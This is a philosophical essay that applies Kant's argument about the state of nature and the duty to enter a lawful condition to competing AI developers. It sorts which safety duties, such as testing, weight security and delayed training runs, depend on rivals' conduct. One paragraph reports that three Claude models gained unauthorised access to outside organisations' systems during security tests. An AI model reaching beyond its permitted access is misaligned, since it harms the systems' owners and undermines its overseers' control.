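Kant saw a similar problem with the ethical community. In the *Religion* he says that the duty to form one differs in kind from all others, because people must work toward a whole without knowing whether it is in their power. He also says that it would be a contradiction for the state to compel its citizens to join an ethical community, since such a community must be free of coercion. Under the corollary to §8, however, people in conflict over what belongs to whom may compel one another to enter a political community. Ripstein considers this compulsion consistent with Josef's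 freedom because it secures his rights as well as Marta's, and says that Josef wrongs her if he resists.

But a right to compel Josef is of little use to Marta if he has all the dogs. Her duty must then concern what she does, since the result isn't up to her. Kant never sets out what one willing person should do among unwilling neighbours, though several of his remarks bear on the question:

- In §15 he says that people may acquire land originally only with a view to a civil condition. Guyer takes this to mean that Marta may claim only as much as would be compatible with laws to which everyone could freely agree, and that she must try to bring such laws about.
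- *Toward Perpetual Peace* includes preliminary articles, which states must observe even while wars continue so that peace remains possible later.
- The same work asks rulers who can't yet repair a defective constitution to accept that it must change, and to keep moving toward the best one.

These remarks suggest that Marta should propose a court, keep proposing one after Josef refuses, and agree if somebody else proposes one. She should also avoid steps that would make a later settlement harder, such as fencing in the valley's only spring. She needn't leave Josef's apples alone in the meantime, because his refusal still leaves her without assurance.

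If Marta wants a court that the landowners choose and Josef wants one that every adult chooses, each can easily claim to be willing to enter a lawful condition and accuse the other of refusing. Ripstein remarks that nobody could have a right to be bound only by laws he happens to agree with. If so, a willing person must be ready to accept a fair court even if she would have chosen a different one. Someone who turns down every proposal but her own looks much like someone who prefers the state of nature.

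### What kind of duty it is

Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, call the duty to enter a lawful condition categorical and perfect. People have it whatever they want, they owe it to one another, and they may compel one another to fulfil it. On this account, if Josef refuses to join, he fails in something he owes Marta rather than merely behaving badly.

Capps and Rivers attach great importance to the word "postulate". Kant spoke of a *principle* of public right in his earlier writings and lectures, but in 1797 he called it a postulate. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he had used that word for things that practical reason must presuppose, such as free will and the existence of God. Capps and Rivers conclude that the postulate of public right both states people's most basic political obligation and is what they must presuppose if they are to recognise anything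 as law. Imagine an assembly in the valley that issues orders and sends men with sticks to enforce them. An observer could record this as behaviour, but to see the orders as law, he would have to understand them as an attempt, perhaps a clumsy one, to let everyone be free under common rules.

This reading explains why Josef can't consistently appeal to the law when it suits him and deny that he has any duty to live under it. It may not persuade someone who makes no such appeal. Capps and Rivers hold that practical reason itself requires the presupposition, but a sceptic would want that shown. They do have good evidence that Kant's view developed. In 1784 he told his students that nobody had yet recognised joining a system of public right as the most basic positive moral obligation. Yet the same student notes contain his argument that people need a state because they lack good will, which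 he had given up by 1797.

According to Guyer, Kant recognises only two kinds of practical reason, prudence and morality. Kant rejects Hobbes's prudential foundation for right, so the duty to found a state must be moral. Guyer adds that it can't be a juridical duty, one that a legal system enforces, "on pain of infinite regress". A legal duty to create the first legal system would need an earlier legal system to enforce it. At some point people must act from respect for the moral law, without being forced to. Guyer therefore calls the duty ethical, though he does not count it among the duties of virtue, which concern one's own perfection and other people's happiness. He says that a nation of devils might work out what a just state would look like but could not will one into existence.

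The regress argument is right about the founders' motives, but it doesn't show that the duty to enter a lawful condition falls outside the duties of right, because those need only be enforceable in principle. Guyer allows people to compel others to join a state, so his view is closer to that of Capps and Rivers than his word "ethical" suggests. Josef owes it to Marta to join, and she may in principle compel him, but whoever joins first must do so without being compelled.

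### Has Kant established the duty?

A. John Simmons argues that people impose obligations on everyone else all the time. His examples include a legal will, which obliges everyone to respect the dead person's wishes, and a children's nature walk on a trail that others use for solitude. If he is right, Marta may have owned her field outright since she first ploughed it. The first defect would then disappear, and a legislature might be useful to her but not necessary. Ripstein replies that a will depends on public institutions, because someone must be entitled to keep others away from the estate between the death and the heir's acceptance. The children spoil the solitary walker's afternoon, but they don't place him under any new duty.

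Slenzok and Trzcionka report a stronger Lockean argument from Billy Christmas. He says people have always had a duty to respect what others legitimately acquire, so when Marta ploughs the field, she only makes that duty apply to a particular thing. Ripstein could answer that somebody still has to decide whether ploughing counts as legitimate acquisition. Christmas accepts that natural law can't settle every such detail and that people need conventions. But he thinks Kantians have the same problem, because founding a state is unilateral too. He asks how Marta can be entitled to set up an authority that fixes everyone's boundaries if she may not fix the boundary of her own field.

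A Kantian can say that making Josef go before a common judge is different from making him accept Marta's boundary, since the judge may rule against her. The difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody has to choose the first judge. If Marta chooses him, Josef may reasonably ask why her choice should bind him. We could ask whether a whole people could consent to the arrangement, which would rule out her brother as judge but wouldn't determine which of several decent candidates to choose.

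Slenzok and Trzcionka base their own argument against provisional ownership on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of rights, in which one person has a right only if another has a matching duty. If nobody has to keep off Marta's field, she has no right to it that a state could secure. Some Kantians reply that when she asks others to respect her claim, she commits herself to a system in which everyone's claims are respected. Slenzok and Trzcionka answer that this commitment could justify force only if somebody else had a matching enforceable right. If her claiming the field created that right, it would be a conclusive right, which is not supposed to exist before there is a state.

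That leaves innate freedom as a basis for the duty, but Slenzok and Trzcionka argue that freedom instead gives people a duty to stay in the state of nature. In their view, a legislature can change anyone's rights whenever it likes. Kant even says that the head of state may coerce everybody else while nobody may coerce him. Under private law, by contrast, people make contracts and choose their own judges, whose rulings bind only the parties. Other judges may then adopt the same rule, which spreads gradually, much as the common law did.

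Their criticism of the state has some force against Kant. Ripstein's requirement that officials act only under law answers part of it, but Kant's exemption for the head of state is hard to reconcile with equal freedom. Their positive argument is much more tentative. They call the duty to stay only *prima facie*, meaning that other considerations may override it, and they leave open whether private law could survive without wars between rival enforcers. They also agree that people need some kind of positive law to fully define their rights.

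Slenzok and Trzcionka come close to accepting Kant's duty on one point. They say that once enough people in a territory follow a rule, a newcomer who rejects it may breach a duty to enter a lawful condition, like someone who keeps driving on the left in a country where people drive on the right. So the disagreement is largely about which institutions the duty requires. But the judges they describe act only when both parties want them to. If Josef turns down every judge Marta suggests, she is in the same position as before, which is the situation Kant's postulate is meant to address.

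## First check: whether AI developers are in a state of nature

Unlike Marta, developers A and B have a court to settle their disputes. If both are based in California and B copies A's code, A can sue, and the court will hear the case whether or not B accepts the judge. If B ignores the judgment, officers can seize its money. Congress and the state legislature can make laws for both companies without their consent. By Kant's definition, A and B have never been in a state of nature, so an argument about farmers without a government seems not to apply to them.

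Garrath Williams's account of corporations in *Kant Incorporated* (2025) strengthens this objection, although he doesn't discuss AI. A corporation is an artificial legal person, which can own things, make contracts and owe debts in its own name. People can't create one just by agreeing to, because an agreement binds only those who make it, while everybody has to treat the corporation as a separate owner and debtor. When the Dutch East India Company started borrowing, its leading merchants signed for the loans and were personally liable. Later, company officials signed instead, and only the company owed the money. According to Williams, only public law can shift liability in this way, so Marta couldn't incorporate her farm without a government.

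Someone who wants to apply Kant's argument to A and B can make three replies:

- The law may have a gap where rules on AI development should be, which leaves A and B in a state of nature on that one matter.
- The existing law may be too weak to give anyone assurance.
- A and B may be in different countries, with no legislature or court over both.

### A gap in the law

Suppose no statute mentions training runs. Company A wants Company B to wait three months for safety work, but no rule requires B to wait and no court will order it to. On this matter, each company does what seems good to it, much as the farmers do.

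Helga Varden's *Leaving the State of Nature* offers the best Kantian support for this reply. She thinks that not every actual society is either in the state of nature or out of it. In his lectures on anthropology, Kant distinguishes four political conditions by whether they contain law, freedom and force. Anarchy has law and freedom without force, despotism has law and force without freedom, barbarism has only force, and a republic has all three. Varden treats these as ideas that no society fits perfectly, so a republic can contain pockets of the other conditions. For example, she says that same-sex couples who can't marry are in a pocket of anarchism because they have no access to family law. Where a husband could legally rape his wife, the wife was in a pocket of barbarism.

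The people in these examples lack a legal protection that others have, but A and B can use the same courts as any other company and probably find it easier than most people to get a hearing from legislators. Varden doesn't extend her idea to unregulated technology. If we do, it applies better to the public than to the companies, because someone living with the risk from B's model might be unable to go to court until the model had harmed her.

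It is also problematic to treat a gap in the law as a return to the state of nature. Varden imagines two people who arrive at a mountain lake at the same moment and want to fish from the same spot. No answer about who should have it is objectively correct, so they need someone with the authority to decide. Now suppose the lake is in a country whose fisheries office has never made a rule about that spot. The office could still make one, and a court would hear the case if one angler pushed the other into the water. Until the office makes a rule, neither angler may enforce his own.

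In a state, the legislature decides which matters need rules. If it leaves something alone, people may do it, subject to the general law on property, contracts and injuries. Williams quotes Kant's remark that a government "does not leave its subjects free to judge what is right or wrong" by their own notions. Kant did limit this authority, since he thought a ruler who tried to settle religious doctrine would be putting himself on a level with his subjects. But how quickly a company may build something dangerous concerns what people may do to one another, which is the proper business of legislation. Varden adds that a state may have to regulate land, the economy and finance in ways that no private person has the authority to. So A couldn't rightfully force B to wait, even if A were correct about the danger.

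Legislatures often fail to regulate something because they haven't noticed a problem or can't agree about it, so the absence of a law on training runs doesn't show that they are safe. But developers still aren't entitled to settle the matter by private judgment. If they were, the users of any new invention, such as the first cyclists, would be back in the state of nature and free to settle questions like right of way by force until the law caught up.

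It is also unclear what A would gain from being in a state of nature. Missing assurance released Marta from a duty to leave Josef's apples alone. The equivalent for A would be a release from its duty to leave B's chips and code alone, and hardly anyone thinks that the lack of an AI statute permits theft. A wants to start its training run on time, and if no law forbids this, A is already legally free to do so. B also takes nothing that belongs to A by refusing to wait. A may lose customers, but it had no right to keep them, just as Ripstein's stamp collectors had no right to the stamp they were saving for.

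### Law that is too weak

A country might have good rules but no means of applying them. For example, it might ban reckless releases but leave enforcement to four inspectors who cannot interpret a developer's test results. Developer A could then complain that developer B is free to ignore the law in practice.

On Ripstein's account, assurance consists mainly in having a remedy, so A would have to show that it has no effective recourse when B violates its rights, not just that B sometimes escapes the consequences. This would be difficult to show for the disputes that companies usually have with each other. If B steals a trade secret or breaks a supply contract, a court can order it to stop and to pay.

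The public has a better case. Suppose B's model causes damage worth fifty times what B owns. The court can award the full sum, but B can't pay it. Williams points out that a corporation which can't pay its debts loses all its capacities, since the rights it had were only acquired ones. Its shareholders don't have to make up the difference, and its directors do only in cases such as fraud or serious carelessness. If people have died, no payment restores what they lost. Ripstein's account of remedies, which works well for a stolen pen, works much less well for harm on this scale.

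The weakness is therefore real, but it lies mostly in what the law gives the public against both companies. Such a country still has law, and its people can use their legislature to repair the remedy, whereas the farmers have to start from nothing.

Law that is weak enough amounts to no law. Williams recalls Hobbes's comparison of corporations to "lesser Commonwealths" inside a greater one, like worms in a man's entrails, and counts "the barons of big tech" among those who would like to act beyond the reach of the state. If a company could ignore court orders and nobody could make it comply, it and everyone around it would be in a state of nature, even if there were laws on the books. Having only a small inspectorate falls far short of that condition.

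### Developers in different countries

Now suppose B is in a rival country. A may still be able to sue in B's courts over the copied code, but the judge there applies laws that A's country had no part in making, and B's government may want B to win. Nobody can order both companies to delay their training runs. The case for applying Kant's argument is much stronger here.

In §§53–61 of the Doctrine of Right, on the right of nations, Kant says that states stand toward one another as individuals do in a state of nature. He calls this a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because the stronger party gets its way. In §54 he judges states willing to stay in this condition as he judged individuals willing to do so, and says that neighbouring states must leave it. Until they do, according to §61, anything they acquire is theirs only provisionally.

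Until there is a court for states, Kant lets a state use force when it believes that another has wronged it. In §56 he even says that one state can wrong a weaker one simply by growing menacingly powerful. His example is the acquisition of territory, and he gives uncertain support at best to a government that might apply this to a rival's lead in AI and conclude that it may bomb data centres. Two years earlier, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he had denied that weaker states may jointly attack a neighbour merely because it has become formidable, since a state that announced such a policy would bring on the evil it feared. In §57 he adds that states at war must fight in ways that leave a later lawful condition possible. They may not use assassins or poisoners, for instance, because this would destroy the trust that a lasting peace requires.

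These rights belong to states. A could not justify breaking into B's servers by citing Kant on war, because A is a private party subject to a government. Kant says the right of nations also covers relations between individuals in different states, but he gives those individuals no power to make war or conclude treaties.

This changes what A can owe B and what A can use as an excuse. Suppose A says it has no duty to slow down because B's government lets B do as it likes. A's government could make a similar argument to B's government in treaty talks. But A's government might still require the safety work, perhaps because it thinks an unsafe model would hurt its own people first. A would then have to obey, and B's freedom abroad would be no defence in court. If A's government required nothing, A could legally go ahead, but only because its own country's law allowed it, and that law would allow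 it even if B had stopped work altogether.

Kant takes a similar line on the trading companies of his day. Williams quotes his attack on the "inhospitable behaviour" of the commercial states, whose visits to foreign lands amounted to conquest. The Dutch and English East India Companies did much of the conquering, but Kant blames the states. Williams leaves international questions aside, so the parallel with AI is an inference. It suggests that when a country lets its developers expose people abroad to serious risks, those people have a complaint against both the country and the developers.

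### What kind of union would be enough

If states must leave the state of nature, it matters what would count as leaving it, and Kant seems to give more than one answer.

In §54 Kant calls for a league without sovereign authority. Its members may renounce it at any time, so they must renew it now and then. In §61 he describes a permanent congress of states that would settle disputes as if by a lawsuit. He says this congress is voluntary and its members can dissolve it, unlike the union of the American states, which rests on a constitution. Both passages support the reading that he wants a voluntary league. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he gives a reason for treating states differently from individuals. A state already has a lawful constitution inside its borders, so others may not force it into a larger one.

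But in the same work he says that, according to reason, states can leave their lawless condition only by accepting public coercive laws, as individuals do, and forming a state of nations that would eventually include all the peoples of the earth. Because states don't want this, he settles for a league as a substitute. In §61 he also says that rights become conclusive only in a universal union of states, like the union that turns a people into a state, though he doubts that anyone could govern a union so large. On this second reading, Kant wants a state of states, and a league is at most a step toward it.

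Capps and Rivers defend a position between these two. They read Kant as calling for a loose confederation of republics that coerces none of its members, and they argue that law can exist between such states without a world state.

Suppose the governments of A and B sign a treaty that limits training runs, sets up a tribunal, and lets either government withdraw on six months' notice. If Kant wants a state of states, the two countries are still in a state of nature, though they have moved in the right direction. If he wants a voluntary league, they have done what he asks. On Capps and Rivers's reading, the treaty could be genuine law, provided that both countries are republics, which for Kant means representative government with separated powers. Many allied democracies would meet this condition, but the rivals whose competition causes the most concern might not.

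On either reading, the treaty does less for assurance than for peace. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage in AI has a strong reason to withdraw, as do members of the alliances in Ripstein's comparison. So even if a league is all that Kant asks of states, or all that anyone can get, it may not give them a common authority that can hold them to their promises. They would then have only partly left the state of nature, because a lawful condition, as defined here, requires enforcement.

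### Do states already have a legal duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before taking preventive measures against activities that might do serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life in human rights law, it requires states to regulate before any catastrophe occurs.

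They accept that nobody knows how likely extinction is and rely only on general agreement that the probability isn't zero. They also acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the content of the precautionary principle, so a reluctant government would contest the step from that principle to a binding duty. In their view, existing rules deal with narrower matters such as privacy and consumer safety, and no legal framework addresses the extinction risk.

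Kant reaches a duty for states by another route. His argument doesn't depend on the probability of a disaster, because states must leave the state of nature even if they are unlikely to hurt one another. The duty that Druzin and colleagues describe is narrower, since a state could start to fulfil it by regulating its own companies, perhaps without entering any union. It is also harder for a state to use a rival's conduct as an excuse for neglecting this duty, because a duty that comes from the right to life is owed to the people whose lives are in danger, and they are no less entitled to protection when another government is careless.

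Kant would probably doubt that such a duty alone takes states out of the state of nature. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he calls Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel, the leading writers on the law of nations, "sorry comforters", because their rules had no legal force over states that answered to no common power. If a government ignored the duty to regulate AI, other governments could protest and some international body might issue an opinion, but it's unclear whether anyone could make that government comply. Still, if the argument succeeds, governments can't treat AI regulation as entirely optional, even before a treaty exists.

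### Who has to act?

Kant's postulate requires people to enter a lawful condition, and A is not a person in his sense. The duty could belong to the company, its directors or its employees, and the consequences differ in each case.

A company has acquired rights and legal duties, but Williams argues that it can't have innate right, which belongs only to human beings. This makes it hard to apply §8 directly to companies, because Kant's claim that nobody owes one-sided restraint depended on innate equality, and Ripstein's case against yielding to Josef depended on Marta's duty to assert her own worth. A company has no such worth to assert. So A doesn't seem to dishonour itself by waiting while B goes ahead, even if A's shareholders lose money. A could still ask its legislature to apply the same rules to B, but that would be a request for fair legislation.

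Williams uses the principle of equality to justify regulating companies. People who act for a corporation gain legal powers that they wouldn't have as private individuals, usually without the matching liability. He thinks this is compatible with equality only if the corporation serves a purpose that can be justified to the public and the state can inspect and reform it. On his view, rules on AI development would be conditions on powers that the law created, not interference with anybody's private freedom. So A can't say that a safety rule takes away a liberty it had before there was law, because A is a corporation and couldn't have existed then.

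The directors who decide whether A delays its training run are human beings, but they act in the company's name. Williams compares them with the trustee of a charity, who can't spend the charity's money on another cause even if she comes to believe it is more important. Similarly, a director of A who wants an international treaty can't spend company funds campaigning for one unless this fits the company's purposes. How much freedom this leaves directors depends on the law. Delaware law, which covers most American business corporations, lets them pursue "any lawful business or purposes", and in some places a benefit corporation can write social benefits into its stated purpose. Directors can probably justify a good deal of safety work as part of running a company responsibly. But Williams warns that legal obligations and competition may leave even well-meaning directors unable to correct a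 market-wide problem.

Employees have less power inside the company. They are legally expected to follow instructions and be loyal to their employer's aims, and Williams points out that they generally have no right to know what their work contributes to. He draws on Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?", which distinguishes between the reasoning people do in a post they hold and the reasoning they address to the public. People must carry out the duties of their post, but as citizens they may openly criticise the arrangements and propose better ones. If the post requires something their conscience forbids, Kant says they would have to resign. Williams suggests that there may now also be a duty to report hidden harm, and notes how much people can suffer for reporting it.

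The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were doing something close to what Kant calls the public use of reason. They addressed a government about rules for the entire industry, and they could do so without neglecting their work or deciding company policy on their own. Williams says that citizens have a duty to press for more rightful conditions. This duty applies to everyone, but an engineer who has seen the test results can contribute knowledge that other citizens lack.

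So the original duty belongs to human beings, who can fulfil most of it only through their state. The legislature can give the company duties of its own, and the directors must see that it performs them. When the rival is abroad, A's people can't enter a lawful condition with B's people until their governments agree on the terms. A's people can press their own government to propose such terms, and the directors can avoid using the company's influence to prevent the proposal.

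Whether A and B are in a state of nature depends on where they are. The answers below are inferences from Kant's argument, and for developers in allied countries they also depend on which reading of his right of nations is correct.

| Where A and B are | Who can make law for both? | Are they in a state of nature? |
|---|---|---|
| The same country | Its legislature, with courts and officers to apply the law | No, even if no statute mentions training runs. Poor remedies for the public are a reason to improve the law. |
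| Allied countries | Their governments, if they agree; or common institutions, where these exist, as in the European Union | Partly. A treaty with a tribunal may be enough if Kant wants a league, but not if he wants a state of states. Strong common institutions bring the pair close to the single-country case. |
| Rival powers | Nobody, unless both governments agree to create an authority | Yes, but the parties are the two states. A and B each remain subject to the law of their own country. |

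## Second check: which safety duties depend on what rivals do

Suppose B is in a rival country, where Kant's argument about missing assurance has the most force. A announces that it will test its models, guard them against theft and slow down as soon as B does the same, and that until then it has no duty to do any of these things. If B complained, it might have to accept this reply. But most of the people A's safety work protects have never built a model and have no way to slow B down.

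### Why the duty not to injure people does not wait

Ripstein stresses that the assurance argument, as Kant formulates it, covers only acquired rights. This can look arbitrary, because Marta doesn't have to stay out of Josef's orchard until she has assurance that he will stay out of her barley, yet she must not hit him even if she has no assurance that he won't hit her.

The difference lies in what each may do if the other doesn't hold back. When Marta goes to the village, she leaves her barley behind and has no right to keep Josef off it. But her body is always with her, and she may push Josef away if he attacks her. He may do the same if she attacks him, so neither gives up any standing by not attacking. Ripstein calls the right to self-defence "purely protective". It lets people keep others off their own bodies and gives them no claim on anybody else's. The duties on the two sides therefore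 match, even without a government.

Ripstein traces this to two features of innate right. People don't have to do anything to acquire their bodies, so nobody puts others under a new duty by claiming one. A person is also never away from her body, so there is no question of what protects it in her absence.

Marta can't push anyone away while she is asleep, however, so her body isn't very secure without public law. One could argue for having a state on that ground alone, but it would be odd to conclude that she may stab Josef in his sleep, since stabbing him wouldn't keep anybody off her. Ripstein accepts that innate right is imperfect in the state of nature but denies that this makes it provisional.

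If A's model could help someone make a poison, the people the poison might kill have a claim on A that does not depend on reciprocity.

### People outside the race, and their property

Many of the harms AI systems could do don't touch anyone's body. An agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, might get into a shop's customer database while the owner is at lunch. The database is like barley in an unattended field, so the assurance argument would apply to it in a valley without a government.

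The shop, however, is in a country with courts. Public law settles who owns the database and gives the owner a remedy against intruders, which makes her right conclusive. Because the same courts would protect A's computers from her, she has also given A all the assurance that Kant asks for, even if B has given none.

A could appeal to §8, where Kant says that I need not leave other people's things alone unless *everyone else* gives me assurance, since B is part of everyone else. Taken literally, though, this would mean that a single holdout anywhere releases all of us from respecting anybody's property. Kant does say that rights become fully conclusive only in a universal union of states, but he doesn't conclude that fellow citizens may rob one another in the meantime. In §42 he asks for security from the person whose possessions are at stake, which fits the shop much better. Besides, B is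 refusing to promise to slow its own work, and it may still be willing to leave A's property alone.

The case of a shop abroad is harder, because no common court has authority over both A and the owner. A's duty not to harm her physically still applies across borders. A's own government may also forbid its companies to break into computers anywhere, and A would then have to stay out of her database. If there is no such law, the owner could still point out that she has never refused a common judge, so A can't treat her as it might treat someone who prefers the state of nature. This gives her less protection than the first shopkeeper has, and Kant's argument probably can't give her more without an agreement between the two states.

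A simpler case is two haulage firms that compete on the same route, one of which stops servicing its brakes. The other may lose contracts if it keeps paying mechanics, but it still must not send out lorries with worn brakes, because pedestrians never joined the competition and can't end it. Ripstein says that people who don't restrict their own conduct may not force others to restrict theirs. The careful firm could invoke this principle against its rival, but not against pedestrians.

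Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a failure of this kind, in which three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had the same duty to those organisations to keep its models out, whatever OpenAI or any other rival had promised or refused to promise.

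### Sorting five safety measures

Ripstein doesn't write about AI, so every entry in the table below is an inference from his account. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Measure | To whom does A owe it? | What right does it protect? | Does it depend on B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous uses | People whom someone could injure or rob with the model's help | Bodily safety, which is innate, and property under public law | No |
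| Keeping agents out of strangers' systems | The owners, and people who rely on the systems | Conclusive property and contract rights; also bodily safety if, for example, a hospital's systems fail | No |
| Securing model weights | People whom a thief could harm with the model | Bodily safety and property | No, although B's conduct may affect how much harm the security prevents |
| Delaying a training run | People whom A would endanger by starting before it had finished the necessary safety work | Bodily safety and property | No, if the safety work needs the time. Yes, if A would wait only to keep level with B |
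| Holding back a release to avoid a race, although the model is safe | Nobody, unless a law or an agreement requires it | None, since B has no right to its market share | Yes, unless A's own law requires it in any case |

In the entry on weights, B's conduct can change how much harm A's security prevents, but it doesn't release A from the duty to protect its model. Suppose B publishes the weights of a model as capable as A's. A thief no longer needs to steal A's model, so A's security prevents less harm than before. A may take this into account when it decides how to spend its security budget, but the duty remains. Similarly, a gunsmith must lock up his rifles even if the gunsmith next door leaves rifles on the pavement. If someone is shot with a rifle from his shop, his neighbor's carelessness doesn't excuse him. B's carelessness could even require more of A, for example if criminals used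 B's model to break into A's computers.

In the training-run case, A owes the public the safety work, not the three-month delay itself. If A could finish the work during the run without endangering anyone, it wouldn't have to wait. Otherwise it must wait, even though B's head start makes waiting a greater disadvantage.

The law may weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, since nobody expects a developer to spend unlimited sums on removing tiny risks. But the customers A would lose to B by delaying should not count as part of that cost. If they did, a race would reduce what A has to do, and a stranger would have less protection against injury whenever A had more to gain from hurrying. Ripstein objects to standards that make one person's rights depend on another's abilities and judgments, so he would probably also object to making them depend on another's profits.

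In the remaining case, A holds back a model that has passed every reasonable test because it worries that B will respond by releasing something untested. People injured by B's model would have a complaint against B, which chose to release it. Foreseeing B's response doesn't make A responsible for it, just as a baker who sells good bread cheaply isn't responsible if a rival starts adding sawdust to his. But if A's release would give B something dangerous, such as a method B could copy without the safeguards, the danger would come partly from A's own product, and A should consider it when testing for dangerous uses.

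So B's conduct does release A from any supposed duty to B to give up an advantage that B won't give up, but that is much less than A claimed.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

Someone could grant that A must not injure people and still deny that it owes it to them to test its models. Suppose A releases an untested model that endangers a thousand people for a year, but nobody gets hurt or learns about the danger. Kant's Doctrine of Right concerns what people outwardly do to one another, and A doesn't seem to have done anything to these people.

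In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek asks why putting others at risk needs a justification at all, whereas most writers on negligence ask which risks are unjustified. Negligence law seems to presuppose that imposing a risk needs a justification, since a person could hardly be at fault for doing so if it could never be impermissible. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), Oberdiek devotes a chapter to "a right against risking".

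Oberdiek's explanation appeals to autonomy. He argues that even a risk that never turns into harm, and that the person at risk never notices, may affect her "normative life" by leaving her with fewer options. He compares this to laying traps where someone might walk, which reduces her autonomy even if she walks elsewhere.

Anthony Sebok, who reviewed the article for Jotwell (2013), an online journal of legal scholarship, finds this step unconvincing. He says that talk of risk "limiting" someone's options is doubly metaphorical. The criticism has some force. A trap on a path closes the path, because whoever takes it gets caught. But if a driver speeds past Marta's house while she sleeps, she has the same options in the morning as she had the night before, so it's difficult to say what she lost.

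Some dangers from AI resemble the trap more than the speeding car. If A's model writes faulty software that hospitals install, the fault stays there, and a patient at one of those hospitals is exposed to it whether or not she knows about it. Other dangers are more like the car, as when A runs an untested agent for an hour and switches it off before it does any damage. Oberdiek's account seems to fit the faulty software better than the agent.

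Legal theorists also disagree about whether people should be liable for risk alone. David McCarthy has suggested that our practices of liability and compensation reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for imposing risks of harm on others. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend his theory against objections from Stephen Perry and Ripstein, who thought closely related ideas were incompatible with central features of negligence law. So anyone who relies on Ripstein for the limits of the assurance argument can't assume that he would let the thousand people sue.

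But A can have a duty to take care before anyone is injured, even if a claim to damages arises only when the injury occurs. Ripstein himself writes that doing my best to avoid injuring you isn't enough, because I have to exercise "the reasonable care of an ordinary person". People have to meet that standard when they act, before anyone knows the outcome. The driver who sped past Marta's house had no right to drive that way, although she can't demand damages from him.

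The objection also gives A no reason to wait for B's assurance. However much B tests, A owes the thousand people tests if risk alone can wrong them and owes them none if it can't.

A legislature could settle much of this by forbidding certain risks in advance. It would have good reason to do so where the possible harm far exceeds what the developer could pay for afterwards.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

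No amount of testing makes a model perfectly safe, and A has to stop at some point, but the phrase "reasonable care" doesn't specify when. A's staff might think six weeks is enough, while outside researchers want six months.

Ripstein accepts that even rights over people's bodies can be indeterminate in this way. He imagines that I shout loudly enough to startle someone standing on the edge of a cliff, but don't touch her. Measuring how much air the shout moved toward her would not settle whether I wronged her, because that depends on what our rights are. A might argue that the same is true of six weeks and six months. It could say that where the public hasn't set a standard, A's own judgment is as good as anyone's, and B's practice is a natural guide.

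This overstates the difficulty in a country with courts. Judges already apply a loose standard of reasonable care, and they will apply it to A if its model injures someone. Even a vague standard can be clear in extreme cases. Almost anyone can see, without a statute, that A should do some testing before it releases a model that can break into computers.

Ripstein's reason for wanting an objective standard also counts against letting A set its own standard. If I could avoid liability just by trying my best, your safety from me would depend on my ability and judgment. So good faith isn't enough. Anthropic did not know that its test machines could reach the internet, but it acknowledges that carefully validating every access path would have helped it find the problem sooner.

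A doesn't wrong anyone merely by testing for less time than a critic would like, because the duty to test doesn't specify how long, and the outside researchers have no more authority than A to decide. Once a legislature has set a required time, A has to follow it even if its own engineers think it excessive.

B's practice is a poor substitute for such a standard, though it may show A what is feasible. If B tests for six months and still sells its models, A can't easily claim that six months of testing is impossible. But if B tests for only a week, that doesn't show that a week is enough or that longer testing is infeasible. If every developer copied the least careful one, they could reduce what they owed the public simply by competing harder, without the public having any say.

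### Racing in order to defend people

A could drop the claim that it owes the public nothing and argue instead that it has to hurry for the public's sake. A would say that B is reckless, and that the best protection against B's model is for A to build a better one first.

The right to self-defence is broad where there is no law. Ripstein says that someone who faces apparent aggression in the state of nature may "shoot first and ask questions later", and Kant holds that a person has no duty of right to show moderation toward a wrongful assailant. But Ripstein adds that this right holds only against an aggressor. If a robber attacks Marta on the road, she may knock him down, but she may not drive her cart through a group of schoolchildren to reach him, however dangerous he is, because the children haven't attacked her.

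The things A does in the name of defence therefore have to be divided in the same way. With a hospital's permission, A may find the weak points in its software and help repair them before anyone uses B's model to exploit them. A may also build filters that block attacks from B's model, or warn its own government about what that model can do. None of this endangers bystanders or requires A to neglect its own tests. But a right of defence against B doesn't entitle A to release an untested model to get ahead of B, because the people who would bear the risk are not aggressors.

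Even against B, A's right is narrower than that of a traveller in a lawless place. Ripstein explains that in a civil condition, a person who claims self-defence has to establish it before a court, and if she fails, she counts as an aggressor. A is subject to such courts, even if B is abroad. Nothing in Ripstein's account makes A the public's protector, either. He points out that in a state of nature, nobody could hold another person to a promise of protection. In a state, people can turn to their government for protection. They haven't given A that authority, and they can't dismiss A if it protects them badly.

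B's directors may also sincerely believe that A is the reckless one and that B must win to keep people safe. According to Ripstein, legal systems assume that at most one of two people who fight can be acting defensively, while the other has at most the excuse of a mistake. If A and B both cut their testing to protect the public from each other, the public gets two poorly tested models, and at least one developer is wrong to think it is acting defensively.

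A better argument for racing rests on reducing total risk rather than on defence. Suppose A could show that hurrying would halve the total chance of a disaster. A would itself put people in some danger to save most of them from a greater one. We accept such choices when a public authority makes them. For example, the law lets an ambulance driver go through a red light in certain circumstances. A private driver who decides for himself that his errand will save lives is in a weaker position, even when he's right. On Kant's account, A's ability to benefit people doesn't give it authority over the risks they bear.

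Many readers will find this hard to accept if the figures are reliable and the government refuses to act. Someone who judges actions only by their results would say that A should hurry, and Kant's argument doesn't show that the results would be better if A waited. In Kant's defense, A would be estimating the danger from its rival, the danger from itself and the benefit of its own success, while standing to earn a great deal if the estimates favor hurrying. At the very least, A should take its figures to a public authority before acting on them.

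### What virtue still asks

A may still have good reasons to do things it doesn't owe B as a matter of right. Suppose A's model has passed its tests, and A could delay the release by a month so that B isn't tempted to skip its own tests. If no law requires the delay, nobody may force A to wait. But the people who run A might choose to wait because they care about those who could be hurt, and that kind of concern is part of virtue.

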